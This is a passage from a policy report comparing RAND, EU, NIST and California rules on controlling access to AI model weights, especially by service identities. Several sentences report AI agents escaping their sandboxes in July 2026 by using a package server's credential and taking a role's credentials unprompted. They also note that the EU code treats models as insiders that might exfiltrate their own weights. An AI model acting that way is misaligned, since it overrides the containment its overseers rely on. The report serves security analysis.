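| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Only on servers; the developer blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Relevant employees, using a hardware security key |
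| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure uses | Only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate machines with a physical limit on how much data can leave | Through simple, specialised hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware modules that can't output the weights | Never alone, and almost always in person |

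RAND calls these levels benchmarks, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, and RAND thinks SL5 is currently impossible to reach.

#### Tracking services and roles

The clearest rule on service identities is part of RAND's SL2, although RAND lists it under assets other than weights. The security team should track which "individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" can access which resources, and frequently remove permissions that are no longer necessary. In the example with 137 effective readers, the team would remove the experiment tracker's permission to read weights.

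SL2's rules for the weights themselves are mostly about employees. Anyone who opens the weights has to use a hardware key, either every time or whenever they haven't used it for a short period, such as 60 seconds. The same applies to anyone working on code that can access the weights, including engineers who could get a checkpoint by changing the evaluation program. But a training job that restarts at night can't touch a hardware key, and RAND doesn't explain what the job should do instead.

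#### Outside services and standing access

At SL3, RAND adds that "No third-party service has access to the weights." A developer at this level couldn't rent inference from a company like Fireworks AI or store checkpoints with an outside experiment tracker. It could still use a cloud provider, but only on a network dedicated to sensitive data and on machines it doesn't share with other customers. It's less clear whether a service agent that the cloud provider manages would count as a third-party service.

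SL3 also requires that nobody have persistent access, so people's permissions have to be renewed periodically. If this applies to software too, a serving machine couldn't keep a permanent right to read its model. A launcher that issues a new credential at each restart would probably satisfy the rule.

Code that accesses the weights should contain as little outside software as possible, and at least two people must approve changes to it, so an ordinary research notebook would not meet either requirement.

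Several people, including a senior executive, must also approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. RAND's examples are setting up a datacentre and duplicating a production model, so the rule presumably doesn't cover routine saves. If it did, a developer with 50 runs that each saved as often as Lablup's cluster would need about 475 approvals a day.

#### A limit on everything that leaves

At SL4, a developer caps the total output of each protected group of machines, for example at 5% of the size of the weights per year. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so a 5% cap would be 100 gigabytes a year.

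That limit would prevent training like Cursor's for Composer 2, which sent a few gigabytes of weight changes to outside clusters at every step. At 3 gigabytes a step, 33 steps would use up the year's allowance. All the machines used in training would have to be inside the same protected group, which RAND allows to be as large as a datacentre.

The cap also limits ordinary answers. At about four bytes per token, 100 gigabytes a year is roughly 800 tokens a second, so a popular service would need many protected groups, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND thinks the right threshold needs more research.

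SL4 also has the strictest rule for software, requiring that the weights be decrypted only inside a sealed part of the processor. That part runs only "prespecified and audited signed code" and outputs only the model's response. As with attestation, a thief could do little with a stolen role alone.

### RAND's later report on research secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the ideas and techniques behind AI models. It doesn't replace the 2024 levels, and a developer can choose a different level for each kind of secret, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas.

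They are more precise about standing access. At level 3, administrators get short-lived credentials with a limited scope, each tied to a specific reason such as a support ticket. The permissions expire after a set period, and the system records every use. The developer also divides its research into compartments, and its access-management system lets an identity into a compartment only if it belongs there.

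These measures protect systems that hold research ideas, but they would work equally well for a storage bucket that holds model weights. They would be particularly useful for the launcher, whose administrators can access every run.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about internal AI tools, such as coding assistants that can read most of a company's code. Such a tool may show users information from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. The experiment tracker in the earlier example created the same problem by fetching files with its own permissions.

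### What NIST guidance adds

Standards from the US agency NIST are relevant here mainly because RAND refers to them. At SL2, RAND expects developers to follow NIST's framework for secure software development. At SL3, it expects the measures in NIST's SP 800-171 or an equivalent. NIST wrote that standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information.

NIST's best-known guide, the Cybersecurity Framework, is less prescriptive. RAND observes that general frameworks like it have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation define its own requirements. That suits a company that mostly risks its own money, but two AI developers could both follow the framework and reach very different conclusions about how many service identities should be able to read their weights.

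### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models create systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is relevant only to the few companies with these duties.

Signing the code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to a model.

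Appendix 4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the main clauses on weights, which the code calls "parameters". GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

| Clause | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 4.2(1) | Keep a secure register of all devices and locations where it stores parameters |
| 4.2(2) | Control access on those devices, with alerts if someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device |
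| 4.2(3) | Encrypt parameters in storage and transit "as appropriate", and keep the keys on a security chip |
| 4.2(4) | Decrypt parameters only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory |
| 4.2(5) | Protect parameters in use with sealed, attested hardware "as appropriate" |
| 4.3(1) | Authorise "only required software and persons", and check this at least every six months |
| 4.3(2) | Review any software interface that can access parameters |
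| 4.3(3) | Make copying through those interfaces harder, for example by limiting output |
| 4.3(4) | Limit how many people have access without such protections |

These clauses apply to unreleased parameters. A serving machine that keeps a decrypted copy on disk to restart faster would violate clause 4.2(4).

#### Authorising software

Clause 4.3(1) matters most for service identities because it treats software as needing its own authorisation. The tracker in the earlier example can keep its records without reading weights, so it isn't "required" and should lose its access to them.

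The clause doesn't define "a piece of software", though. A developer could authorise its evaluation system once and let every job share a role that reads all 50 runs, or it could authorise each job separately for one run. Both seem to fit the wording, but someone who stole one job's credentials could read 50 runs in the first case and one in the second.

Signatories must also enforce the authorisation through multifactor authentication, which software can't perform. The nearest equivalent is probably a valid role combined with attestation. It would help if the Commission confirmed that this meets the requirement.

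Six months is also a long time between checks. If someone grants an evaluation job access for one afternoon, just after a check, and forgets to remove it, the job could keep that access for almost six months before anyone has to review it.

#### People who could get access

Clause 4.4(1) comes closest to the idea of an effective reader. It requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", permission to read or change unreleased parameters. It also covers the systems that manage that access. A developer would therefore have to check the engineers who can change its evaluation code, and the six who run the launcher, even if none of them appears in the bucket's policy.

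A background check doesn't reduce anyone's access. Clause 4.3(4) limits how many people can have access, but not how many service identities can. A developer could cut its list of authorised staff to ten and still have 200 service identities that can read the weights.

Appendix 4.4 also treats AI models as insiders that might copy their own weights or sabotage the company. Its remedy is to run them in sandboxes. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped theirs partly by using a package server's credential, so a sandbox also needs credentials with narrow permissions to be effective.

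#### When the duty begins and ends

A signatory must protect a model's parameters until it publishes or securely deletes them, so forgotten checkpoints from an old project remain covered.

The European Commission's code has one large exemption from its security commitment, for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for preventing dangerous uses, because a thief could download the better model for free. But as open models improve, more of a developer's older models fall outside the commitment, even if they're still commercially valuable.

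The code also creates some new demand for access. Signatories must give evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, adequate access to a model, which can include its internal activations and gradients, and must consider the security risks of doing so. Evaluators could do much of the work without a copy of the weights by using the same remote interfaces as interpretability researchers.

### California's SB 53

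SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), its main part begins at Section 22757.10 of California's Business and Professions Code.

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, and to update it at least once a year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, gives the same wording.

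The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to describe their security but doesn't set a minimum level for it. Its findings list greater transparency as an aim of the law. A developer whose 40 researchers all share one powerful notebook role could probably meet this requirement by describing its practices accurately, although it might be reluctant to publish them.

The wording covers service identities only indirectly. "Modification" corresponds to the write permission and "transfer" to copying the weights out. A person who misuses a role to do either would be an internal or external party. An AI agent that takes a role's credentials without anyone telling it to, as happened in July 2026, isn't obviously a party, though the developer would be responsible for it.

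Developers may also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A list of the roles that can read the weights would help an attacker, so a developer would have a good reason to redact it. The public will probably see only general statements about access control.

SB 53 might still give general standards more influence, because the framework must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards. If a company names a NIST standard in its framework, others can hold it to that public statement.

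### What have developers promised?

Some developers have written their own safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. These policies base a model's protections on its capabilities. In 2024 RAND found that such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". RAND offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

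OpenAI made a newer promise after the July intrusions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, lists "further controlling access to model weights" among the safeguards the company is strengthening. OpenAI cites the incident and the capabilities of its then upcoming Astra model as reasons.

The promise has no number or deadline, and it doesn't specify whether the new controls apply to employees, service identities or both. OpenAI had already locked down the checkpoints of the models involved in the incident, so the promise presumably covers other models too.

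OpenAI is more specific about monitoring. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement-learning training and evaluations involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI could make an equally specific commitment about weights, such as letting no more than 20 service identities read a given model, each for a single run, and having an auditor confirm this every three months.

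There may be security reasons for giving less detail. The names of the roles and buckets would be useful to an intruder, but the total number of identities probably wouldn't help much.

### Which commitments can an outsider check?

The public can check whether a California framework exists, when the developer last updated it and what the unredacted parts contain, but not whether a statement such as "we restrict access to authorised personnel" covers the shared notebook role.

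Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office on how they reduce risks, and the Commission can request further information. It could ask for the register of copies and the results of the latest six-monthly check. To judge whether the list of authorised software is complete, it would also need to know who can change that software or pass its roles to new jobs.

Outside testers may learn the most, if a developer hires them. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an expert team the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials. The team can also ask for any other access it needs, so it could request the credentials of one evaluation job and test how many checkpoints it can reach with them. The European Commission's code requires frequent attack tests "as appropriate", but it requires independent security reviews only if a signatory's own expertise is inadequate.

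The code also includes rewards for members of the public who find flaws in public-facing systems, but those people wouldn't normally be able to test a private weight bucket or the roles that can read it.

Outsiders currently cannot verify OpenAI's promise about weights from its announcement, because the announcement contains no figure or date to compare with what the company does.

### Which texts cover service identities?

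In this table, "explicit" means that a text names software, services or roles as things whose access a developer must control.

| Text | Coverage | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | By implication | The log records which account read the weights |
| RAND, SL2 | Explicit | Track the access of services, roles and processes, and remove what they don't need |
| RAND, SL3 | Explicit | No third-party services; minimal outside code in software that accesses weights |
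| RAND, SL4 | Explicit | Only audited, signed code can decrypt weights |
| RAND, SL5 | Explicit | Hardware modules allow only fine-tuning and inference |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, level 3 | By implication | Only identities with the right attributes can enter a compartment |
| EU code, clause 4.3(1) | Explicit | Authorise only required software, and check at least every six months |
| EU code, clause 4.3(4) | Silent | Limits the number of people only |
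| California's SB 53 | By implication | Describe protection against internal and external parties |
| OpenAI's promise of August 2026 | Silent | Further control of access to weights, with no detail |
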